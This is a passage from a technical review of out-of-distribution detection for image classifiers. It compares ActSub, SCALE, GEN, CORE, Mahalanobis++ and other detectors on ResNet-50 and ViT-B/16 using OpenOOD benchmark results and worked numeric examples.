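The small head above gives the logits 9 and −3 for both (5, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 8) because it ignores the third feature. ASH-P, set to keep only the largest feature, reduces the first vector to (5, 0, 0), with logits of 10 and −5, and the second to (0, 0, 8), with logits of 0 and 0. SCALE, with the largest feature as the top group, multiplies the first vector by 4.95 and the second by 5.75. After the split, both vectors have the same decisive component, (2, −2, 0), so every shaping rule gives the same result for both.

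Projection can also bring the cancellation problem to a ResNet, which Zöngür and colleagues do not discuss. In the example, the original features are all positive, but the decisive component contains a negative value. Its values add up to zero, so r is zero, exp(r) is 1, and SCALE changes nothing. On a ViT, projection does not remove the negative values.

### What the ResNet-50 ablations say about interference

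The table shows results on the OpenOOD benchmark, in percent. The null-space row shows results after removing only the directions that have no effect on the logits.

| Score on ResNet-50 | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE on all features | 81.36 | 59.76 | 96.53 | 16.53 |
| SCALE with the null space removed | 81.68 | 59.71 | 96.35 | 17.80 |
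| SCALE on the decisive component | 84.90 | 56.39 | 93.58 | 29.31 |
| Cosine score on the insignificant component | 67.51 | 76.27 | 92.74 | 29.51 |
| ActSub, both scores multiplied | 84.24 | 52.60 | 96.96 | 14.29 |

Restricting SCALE to the decisive component raises the near-OOD AUROC by 3.5 points but lowers the far-OOD AUROC by 3.0. In the older ImageNet test, AUROC fell only on Textures, from 97.37% to 89.09%, and rose on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. The removed directions therefore help SCALE on textures, even though they seem to disturb it on near-OOD images. The cosine score makes up for this loss because it reaches 98.33% on Textures by itself.

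Removing the null space is the cleanest test of interference. It leaves every logit unchanged, and afterwards two images with the same logits always have the same features, so shaping can't treat them differently. This removal improves SCALE's near-OOD AUROC on ResNet-50 by only 0.3 points, so interference in this strict sense barely hurts its performance.

The larger gain appears only when ActSub also drops directions with small but nonzero singular values. That step changes the logits as well as the shaping, so the gain may come from the change in the logits. Computing the energy score on the decisive component without shaping would separate the two effects, but Zöngür and colleagues do not report that result.

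As further evidence, the paper reports that SCALE on all features gets worse above the 85th percentile, while ActSub's near-OOD AUROC keeps rising up to the 95th. It argues that once the interference is removed, a smaller top group is enough to capture the features that matter. But the projection also makes the features signed, which changes how r depends on the percentile and could also explain the curve.

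The benefit also depends on the shaping rule. ActSub improved the near-OOD AUROC of ASH-S by 4.4 points and that of SCALE by 2.9, but ReAct gained only 0.3 and fell from 73.03% to 71.53% on SSB-hard. This makes sense if ignored directions mainly affect which features count as the largest, since ReAct uses a fixed ceiling and doesn't rank features within an image.

ActSub with SCALE reached 81.14% on SSB-hard. This is above the limit of about 79%, so the method must score some of the mislabelled images lower than ordinary ImageNet images.

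Multiplying SCALE by a similarity score does not by itself produce ActSub's full gain. Zöngür and colleagues combined SCALE with NNGuide, an existing detector that multiplies the energy score by a picture's similarity to neighbouring training pictures, calculated from all the features. In the older test this combination gave 95.51%, slightly below SCALE alone (95.71%), while ActSub reached 96.74%. Within ActSub, the choice of features for the cosine score matters less. Replacing the insignificant component with the full vector lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points on near-OOD and 1.0 on far-OOD.

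The MobileNetV2 results best support the projection, because most of the improvement there came before ActSub used any similarity to training images. In the older test, SCALE averaged 95.00% on the decisive component, compared with 92.52% on all features. Adding the cosine score raised the average only to 95.37%. The cosine score alone averaged 76.20% and was strong only on Textures.

### GEN: an entropy of the largest probabilities

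Because shaping rules do worse on vision transformers, Zöngür and colleagues also tried ActSub with a score that involves no shaping. They chose GEN, short for generalized entropy, which Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, designed for classifiers that reveal only their output probabilities. Sort the softmax probabilities from largest to smallest as p_1, p_2, …. The score is

S_GEN = −Σ p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ, summed over m = 1 to M.

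For ImageNet, the recommended settings are γ = 0.1 and M = 100. Each term is zero if p_m is exactly 0 or 1 and rises steeply as p_m moves away from either value. The score is therefore close to zero if one class receives nearly all the probability, and strongly negative if many classes share it.

Suppose a network gives two pictures the same maximum softmax probability, 0.90. For the first, a single other class receives the remaining 0.10. For the second, ten other classes receive 0.01 each. GEN gives the first picture a score of −2 × 0.79 = −1.57 and the second −(0.79 + 10 × 0.63) = −7.09. The second scores lower because its remaining probability is spread over more classes.

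The same sensitivity is a problem among the smallest probabilities. If 900 further classes each had a probability of one in a million, they would add about 226 to the sum. Doubling those probabilities would add another 16, far more than the difference between the two pictures' sums. *GEN* therefore sums over only the M most probable classes.

Like the maximum softmax probability, GEN does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The table compares GEN with the energy score in experiments from the paper *GEN*. It shows average AUROC in percent over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that are especially likely to mislead classifiers. ResNet-50-D is a refined version of ResNet-50.

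| Network | Energy score | GEN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50-D | 71.25 | 82.75 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 72.81 | 84.61 |
| Swin-B | 87.81 | 91.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.89 | 94.31 |

GEN helps most where the energy score is weak, on both the convolutional network and DeiT. The energy score is already strong on the ViT-B/16 in this table, which classifies 85.43% of ImageNet validation images correctly, about four points more than the ViT-B/16 in the OpenOOD tests.

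In the GEN version of ActSub, the head receives the decisive component without shaping, and GEN scores the resulting probabilities. The product formula needs a change because the GEN score is never positive, so multiplying it by a larger similarity would lower the score of a familiar picture. Dividing by S_ins^λ would solve this, but Zöngür and colleagues do not say what they did.

### Results on ViT-B/16

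The next table gives their OpenOOD results for ViT-B/16, in percent. KNN compares a picture's features with those of its nearest training pictures. RMDS measures how close a picture is to the nearest class average, compared with how close it is to the average of all training pictures. ViM combines the energy score with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

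| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 59.03 | 93.94 | 75.22 | 86.93 |
| GEN | 76.30 | 70.78 | 91.35 | 32.23 |
| ActSub with SCALE | 77.12 | 65.84 | 90.64 | 31.00 |
| ActSub with GEN | 78.45 | 64.10 | 91.62 | 29.19 |
| KNN | 74.11 | 70.47 | 90.81 | 31.93 |
| ViM | 77.03 | 73.73 | 92.84 | 29.18 |
| RMDS | 80.09 | 65.36 | 92.60 | 28.76 |

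ActSub achieves most of the recovery with SCALE still in place. It raises SCALE's AUROC by 18.1 points on near-OOD and 15.4 on far-OOD, and replacing SCALE with GEN adds only another 1.3 and 1.0. A user can therefore keep shaping on this transformer and still get a usable detector.

The gain looks much smaller against a better baseline. GEN alone, without any projection or training data, is 0.8 points behind ActSub with SCALE on near-OOD and 0.7 points ahead on far-OOD. Adding ActSub to GEN improves AUROC by 2.2 points on near-OOD and 0.3 on far-OOD. FPR95 improves more clearly, by 6.7 and 3.0 points.

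RMDS has a higher AUROC than either version of ActSub on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. ActSub with GEN beats RMDS only on near-OOD FPR95, by 1.3 points. But ActSub also works on ResNet-50, where RMDS reaches only 76.99% AUROC on near-OOD and 86.38% on far-OOD. Averaged over the two networks, ActSub with SCALE has the highest AUROC of all the detectors compared, at 80.68% on near-OOD and 93.80% on far-OOD.

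The choice of decisive score still depends on the network. On ResNet-50, ActSub with GEN reached a near-OOD AUROC of 77.81%, more than six points below ActSub with SCALE. ActSub improved GEN by 1.0 point on near-OOD and 6.1 points on far-OOD, a different split from the one on ViT-B/16. The idea that the insignificant component mainly helps with far-OOD images fits ResNet-50 much better than ViT-B/16.

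### A head without a null space

One reason for the difference may be the shape of W. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 768 columns has a null space only if some columns are linear combinations of others, which training does not specifically encourage. Every direction in the feature space of ViT-B/16 can therefore affect the logits at least slightly.

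A feature direction that shifts all logits equally may also not exist. The 768 features can move the logits only within a 768-dimensional subspace of the 1,000-dimensional logit space, and that subspace may not include an equal shift of all logits. On ResNet-50, the equal-shift direction contributed much of what the cosine score detected.

The split on ViT-B/16 thus depends only on small singular values, and the boundary at k separates directions that affect the classifier's output more from those that affect it less. ActSub's derivation starts from directions that leave the output exactly unchanged, but this network may have none. Swin-B, with 1,024 features, has a null space of at least 24 dimensions, but ViT-B/16 is the only transformer Zöngür and colleagues tested.

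### Which step rescues SCALE

ActSub restricts SCALE to the decisive component and adds a comparison with training images. Zöngür and colleagues report no ablation on ViT-B/16 that separates the effects of these two changes. Setting λ to zero would show the effect of the projection, and multiplying the original SCALE score by S_ins would show the effect of the comparison.

KNN's result suggests that the comparison with training data could account for much of ActSub's performance. KNN does not use the logits, yet it comes within 3.0 points of ActSub with SCALE on near-OOD and slightly exceeds it on far-OOD. The features of ViT-B/16 clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures by their similarity to training data, so any score that includes this similarity has a good chance of beating SCALE alone.

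There is also reason to doubt that the projection repairs r, because the decisive component of a ViT's features still contains both positive and negative values. The projection might change how r behaves, though, because it breaks the zero sum that LayerNorm imposes on the normalised features. The direction of that change is unknown without measurements of r on the decisive component.

The absolute-value correction from Kim and colleagues, which uses neither a projection nor a cosine score, raised SCALE's average AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 13.3 points. Under the same weighting of the five collections, ActSub with SCALE averages 85.2%, a gain of 16.5 points. Correcting the scaling factor alone therefore achieves about four fifths of ActSub's gain.

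Most of SCALE's loss on ViT-B/16 can therefore be explained without interference. Interference could still be a cause, because two different repairs can compensate for the same fault. Applying SCALE with absolute values to the decisive component would test whether removing the insignificant directions still helps once values of opposite sign no longer cancel.

### Data and tuning

ActSub needs a linear head and access to training images, but not their labels. On ImageNet, 10% of the training set is about 120,000 images. Storing 2,048 features for each takes roughly a gigabyte at four bytes per number.

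ActSub works with much less data. On ResNet-50, cutting the sample to 1% lowered AUROC from 84.24% to 83.33% on near-OOD and from 96.96% to 96.69% on far-OOD. Zöngür and colleagues also grouped the training features with k-means clustering and stored only the cluster centres. With about 1,200 centres (0.1% of the training set), ActSub reached 83.73% on near-OOD and 96.85% on far-OOD. The researchers used cluster centres for all the ViT-B/16 results because the centres worked better on that model.

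The rule of equal lengths sets k without any OOD images, but λ and the settings of the decisive score require tuning. For the OpenOOD results, Zöngür and colleagues used the benchmark's validation images, which include OOD examples. When tuning SCALE's percentile or GEN's settings, they also counted ImageNet-R as ID data. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes as drawings, sculptures and other stylised renditions. They included these images to make the decisive score respond more to content than to style.

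SCALE's published settings were tuned without ImageNet-R, so part of ActSub's lead over SCALE may come from ActSub's extra validation data. Comparing the two methods after tuning both on the same images would settle this.

On ResNet-50, λ had little effect on near-OOD detection, but raising it from zero improved far-OOD detection considerably. The best value varies between networks. Zöngür and colleagues used 2 for ResNet-50, 0.5 for MobileNetV2, 1 for ViT-B/16 with SCALE and 0.5 for ViT-B/16 with GEN. Anyone using another transformer would therefore have to tune λ again.

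## Detectors that score what the classifier ignores

On ViT-B/16, ActSub worked slightly better with GEN, which does no shaping, than with SCALE, so transformers may not need shaping. Several detectors leave the features unchanged and measure how well those features match the training images. One of them, CORE, also splits the features into two parts, but along a different direction for each predicted class.

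### How CORE works

CORE, from Yang and colleagues, starts from the class that the network predicts. If w is that class's weight vector, CORE splits the features z into

z_∥ = (z · w / ‖w‖²) w and z_⊥ = z − z_∥.

The first part lies along w and determines the predicted class's logit, apart from any bias. The remainder is perpendicular to w and adds nothing to that logit.

During setup, CORE averages the remainders of each class's training pictures and keeps the direction of that average as m_c. For a new picture assigned to class c, the remainder score is the cosine similarity between z_⊥ and m_c. The idea is that pictures of one class resemble each other in ways that the class's weights don't use. An OOD picture may get a high logit for the class, but its remainder is unlikely to point in the direction of m_c.

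The other score is the ordinary energy score. CORE puts the two on the same scale by subtracting each score's mean on training images and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds them.

Suppose a head takes two features and has no biases, and its weight rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). It assigns both pictures in the table to the first class. That class's average remainder points along (1, −1).

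| Picture | Logits | z_∥ | z_⊥ | Cosine | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, (3, 1) | 4, 2 | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 1 | 4.13 |
| OOD, (1, 3) | 4, −2 | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 4.00 |

The two pictures have nearly the same energy score but opposite cosines. If the energy score has a training mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the cosine has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, CORE scores the ID picture 0.8 and the OOD picture −2.0. With two features the cosine can only be 1 or −1, but with the 768 features of ViT-B/16 it can take any value in between.

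### What the remainder adds

Yang and colleagues tested each score alone and then together, using about 13 training images per class for the ImageNet networks. The table shows the average AUROC in percent over eight OOD datasets. The last column gives the correlation between the two scores on ID images. WRN-40-2 is a wide variant of ResNet.

| Network, ID data | Energy alone | Remainder alone | Both | Correlation |
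|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 0.08 |
| WRN-40-2, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 0.07 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 0.06 |

On ViT-B/16, the remainder alone beats the energy score by three points, and combining the two scores adds another two. However, CORE is slightly worse than the energy score on FPR95 (61.8% versus 60.7%) and has a lower AUROC on SSB-hard (70.1% versus 71.5%).

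The remainders of ID pictures also line up with their class average more clearly on transformers. The average cosine was 0.267 higher for ID than for OOD pictures on ViT-B/16 and 0.325 higher on Swin-B, compared with 0.086 on ResNet-50. But a larger gap doesn't guarantee better detection, since the remainder alone does better on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/16. Part of the difference in gaps may come from the sign of the features. If all features are non-negative, the remainders of all pictures may share a common direction, which would keep the cosines of OOD pictures high too.

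### Whether the two scores fail independently

Yang and colleagues argue that the two scores fail approximately independently because z_∥ and z_⊥ are at right angles, but components at right angles can still be statistically dependent. For example, the x and y coordinates of points along the line y = x are measured at right angles, yet they rise and fall together.

The energy score also depends on the remainder, because it uses all the logits and the remainder can contribute to every logit except the predicted class's. In the example, the ID picture's second logit comes entirely from its remainder, so the two pictures have different energy scores even though z_∥ is the same. "What the classifier ignores" is therefore a loose description of the remainder, which on ViT-B/16 covers 767 of the 768 dimensions.

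As evidence of independence, Yang and colleagues cite correlations of 0.30 for ResNet-18, with photographs of house numbers as OOD data, and 0.40 for ResNet-50, with ImageNet-O. Both values come from convolutional networks and show moderate dependence. The evidence is stronger for ViT-B/16, where the correlation was 0.07 on ID images and averaged 0.10 on OOD images. Since the correlation reached 0.49 on WRN-40-2, the near-independence on transformers must come from the transformers themselves rather than from the geometry of the split.

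A low correlation doesn't predict a large benefit either. Combining the scores helped most on WRN-40-2, where they were most correlated. The combination improved on the better of the two scores by 3.6 points there, compared with 2.0 on ViT-B/16.

The paper also describes the sum as flagging a picture if either score is unusually low. A sum only approximates this, because a high value in one score can offset a low value in the other. Taking the lower of the two scores would come closer, but a smoothed version of that rule reached only 82.8% on ViT-B/16.

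Two existing detectors, CoP and CoRP, give a rough idea of whether the split itself matters. Yang and colleagues describe both as measuring the cosine similarity between a picture's features and class prototypes, without a split. On ViT-B/16, CoP reached 68.1% and CoRP 77.2%, below the 82.3% of the remainder alone. This favours the split, but both detectors also use principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which the features vary, so the difference may not be due to the split alone.

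### Normalising before measuring distance: Mahalanobis++

In the Mahalanobis detector, the distance to a class average μ_c is

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where the covariance matrix Σ describes how training pictures vary around their class averages. Deviations count for more in directions where pictures of the same class vary little. All classes share one Σ, so the method assumes that they vary in the same way.

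Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that many networks violate this assumption because the lengths of their feature vectors vary widely between and within classes. They demonstrated the effect on a SwinV2-B by rescaling the features of OOD pictures from NINCO. The detector caught every picture when they doubled the features, but accepted every one when they halved the features or set them all to zero.

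Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the class averages and covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new picture. On the SwinV2-B, this reduced the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. It also fixed failures on simple synthetic images, such as single-colour pictures, which often produce short feature vectors. The original detector had an FPR95 of at least 10% on ten of the 17 sets of these images, while Mahalanobis++ was below 10% on all 17.

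Yang and colleagues tested a detector that fits the same description under the name MDS++. On ViT-B/16 it reached an AUROC of 84.1%, almost the same as CORE's 84.3% and well above the original Mahalanobis detector's 77.2%. On the five OpenOOD collections alone, MDS++ averages 85.8% and CORE 84.2%. CORE's small overall lead comes from ImageNet-O, SUN and Places, and *ViM* criticises SUN and Places for containing many pictures indistinguishable from ID ones.

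### Residual length, neighbours and decision boundaries

ViM also combines the energy score with a remainder, but it measures the remainder's length instead of its direction. It finds the main directions in which training features vary, takes the part r of a picture's features outside them, and computes

S = log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c) − α‖r‖.

The constant α scales the residual length ‖r‖ so that its average over the training images equals the average of their largest logits. On a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, *ViM* reports an AUROC of 94.9% for the energy score, 92.9% for the residual length and 96.2% for the two combined. Yang and colleagues, however, found that ViM scored 77.4% on ViT-B/16, two points below the energy score alone.

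The nearest-neighbour detector scores a picture by its distance to the k-th closest training picture, and its performance depends heavily on the amount of training data. On ViT-B/16, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 77.8% with all the training pictures, 37.0% with 10% of them, and 44.8% with 1%. An AUROC below 50% means the detector usually ranked OOD pictures as closer to the training data than in-distribution ones. They blame hubness, a tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few vectors to be the nearest neighbours of many others, which makes OOD pictures look close to the training data.

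The choice of k may matter too. If k stays the same while the sample shrinks, the k-th neighbour is more likely to belong to another class. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) lists ResNet-50 results in which k fell from 1,000 to 10 when the sample was cut to 1%, and AUROC hardly changed (85.0% against 84.6%).

NNGuide also uses neighbouring training images but is less sensitive to sample size. Its AUROC on ViT-B/16 was 80.0% with 1% of the training data and 79.5% with all of it. But this was less than a point above the energy score. Kim and colleagues measured 84.6% on their ViT-B/16, more than 12 points above the energy score on that model.

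Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, estimates how far the features would have to move before the network predicted another class. Its estimate for class c is the gap between the predicted class's logit and that of class c, divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. fDBD averages this over all other classes, then divides by the distance from z to the mean of all training features. In the small example above, the distance to the boundary is 1 for the ID picture and 3 for the OOD picture, so with a training mean of zero, fDBD would wrongly give the OOD picture the higher score. This happens because fDBD does not use information about the usual remainder of each class.

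Liu and Qin report an average AUROC of 92.89% for fDBD on a ViT-B/16, compared with 92.77% for ViM and 91.76% for nearest neighbours. They tested on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, but not on SSB-hard or NINCO. On the five OpenOOD collections, Kim and colleagues measured 82.51% for fDBD and 82.92% for their own anti-coherence method.

fDBD can also be combined with shaping. On ResNet-50, SCALE raised its average AUROC from 89.26% to 95.61%, about the same as SCALE with the energy score. Liu and Qin did not test the combination on the ViT.

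### How far the ranking depends on the checkpoint

Müller and Hein compared these detectors, except CORE, on 44 networks. The table shows results for six versions of ViT-B/16, averaged over the five OpenOOD datasets. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Augreg is a tuned combination of augmentation and regularisation, and miil is another training recipe.

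| Training | ReAct | ViM | Nearest neighbours | NNGuide | fDBD | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K, original | 30.9 | 29.0 | 38.6 | 35.4 | 35.7 | 30.9 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, augreg | 36.0 | 26.9 | 54.3 | 45.6 | 36.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, augreg2 | 41.1 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 42.2 | 51.4 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-21K, miil | 34.6 | 37.8 | 45.0 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 30.4 |
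| ImageNet-1K only, augreg | 56.2 | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.1 | 63.5 | 49.6 | 48.0 |
| CLIP | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 28.1 |

The augreg and augreg2 rows compare two networks that started from the same pretrained weights and differ only in the final training on ImageNet-1K, including its learning rate and augmentation. The augreg2 network classifies slightly better (85.1% accuracy against 84.5%), but the FPR95 of both ViM and the original Mahalanobis detector is roughly twice as high with augreg2. Either detector's result on one ViT-B/16 checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

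Mahalanobis++ varies less between these two networks. It has the lowest error of the detectors shown in every row except augreg, where feature lengths already vary little. Its FPR95 averaged 34.9% over all 44 networks, compared with 41.9% for ViM, 44.8% for NNGuide, 47.8% for fDBD and 48.9% for nearest neighbours.

A detector that doesn't use shaping isn't necessarily better. ReAct beats nearest neighbours and fDBD on all six ViTs, mostly because the energy score is already strong on them. ReAct's clipping changes the energy score's FPR95 by less than five points on each. ASH-S, by contrast, has an FPR95 between 62.6% and 99.5%.

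### Choosing by data, memory and tuning

The next table compares what each detector needs on ViT-B/16. The storage figures assume 768 features, 1,000 classes and four bytes per number. The last two columns give the AUROC (%) that Yang and colleagues measured with 1% and 100% of the training images.

| Detector | Training pictures | Storage | Settings to choose | AUROC, 1% | AUROC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
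| SCALE with anti-coherence | none | none | percentile and penalty strength | – | – |
| fDBD | unlabelled, for one mean | up to 4 MB | none | – | – |
| CORE | labelled | 3 MB | none | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | labelled | 5 MB | none | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| ViM | unlabelled | 1 MB | number of main directions | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| NNGuide | unlabelled | 39 MB at 1% | number of neighbours | 80.0 | 79.5 |
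| Nearest neighbours | unlabelled | 3.9 GB at 100% | number of neighbours | 44.8 | 77.8 |

With 1% of the data, CORE and Mahalanobis++ both lost less than a point on ViT-B/16. CORE therefore had no visible advantage there, although Yang and colleagues argue that it needs less data because an average direction is easier to estimate than a covariance matrix. CORE runs faster, but both methods add very little time. On ResNet-50, CORE added less than 0.001 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 0.01 for Mahalanobis++ and 0.34 for nearest neighbours with 1% of the data.

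CORE can also weight its two scores unequally, but the weights need little tuning. Its average AUROC over the five networks stayed between 84.1% and 84.9% as the energy score's share of the weight varied from 30% to 70%.

When some labelled training images are available for a transformer, Mahalanobis++ is the safest choice because it has done well on the widest range of checkpoints. CORE is better for someone who wants one detector for both transformers and convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, it matches SCALE at 86.7%, while Mahalanobis++ reaches 82.5%.

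A repaired shaping rule makes most sense when no training images are available. On Kim and colleagues' ViT-B/16, the anti-coherence method stored no images and scored 1.1 points below nearest neighbours and 1.6 below NNGuide. But its two settings were chosen using OOD examples, and CORE and Mahalanobis++ don't require such examples.
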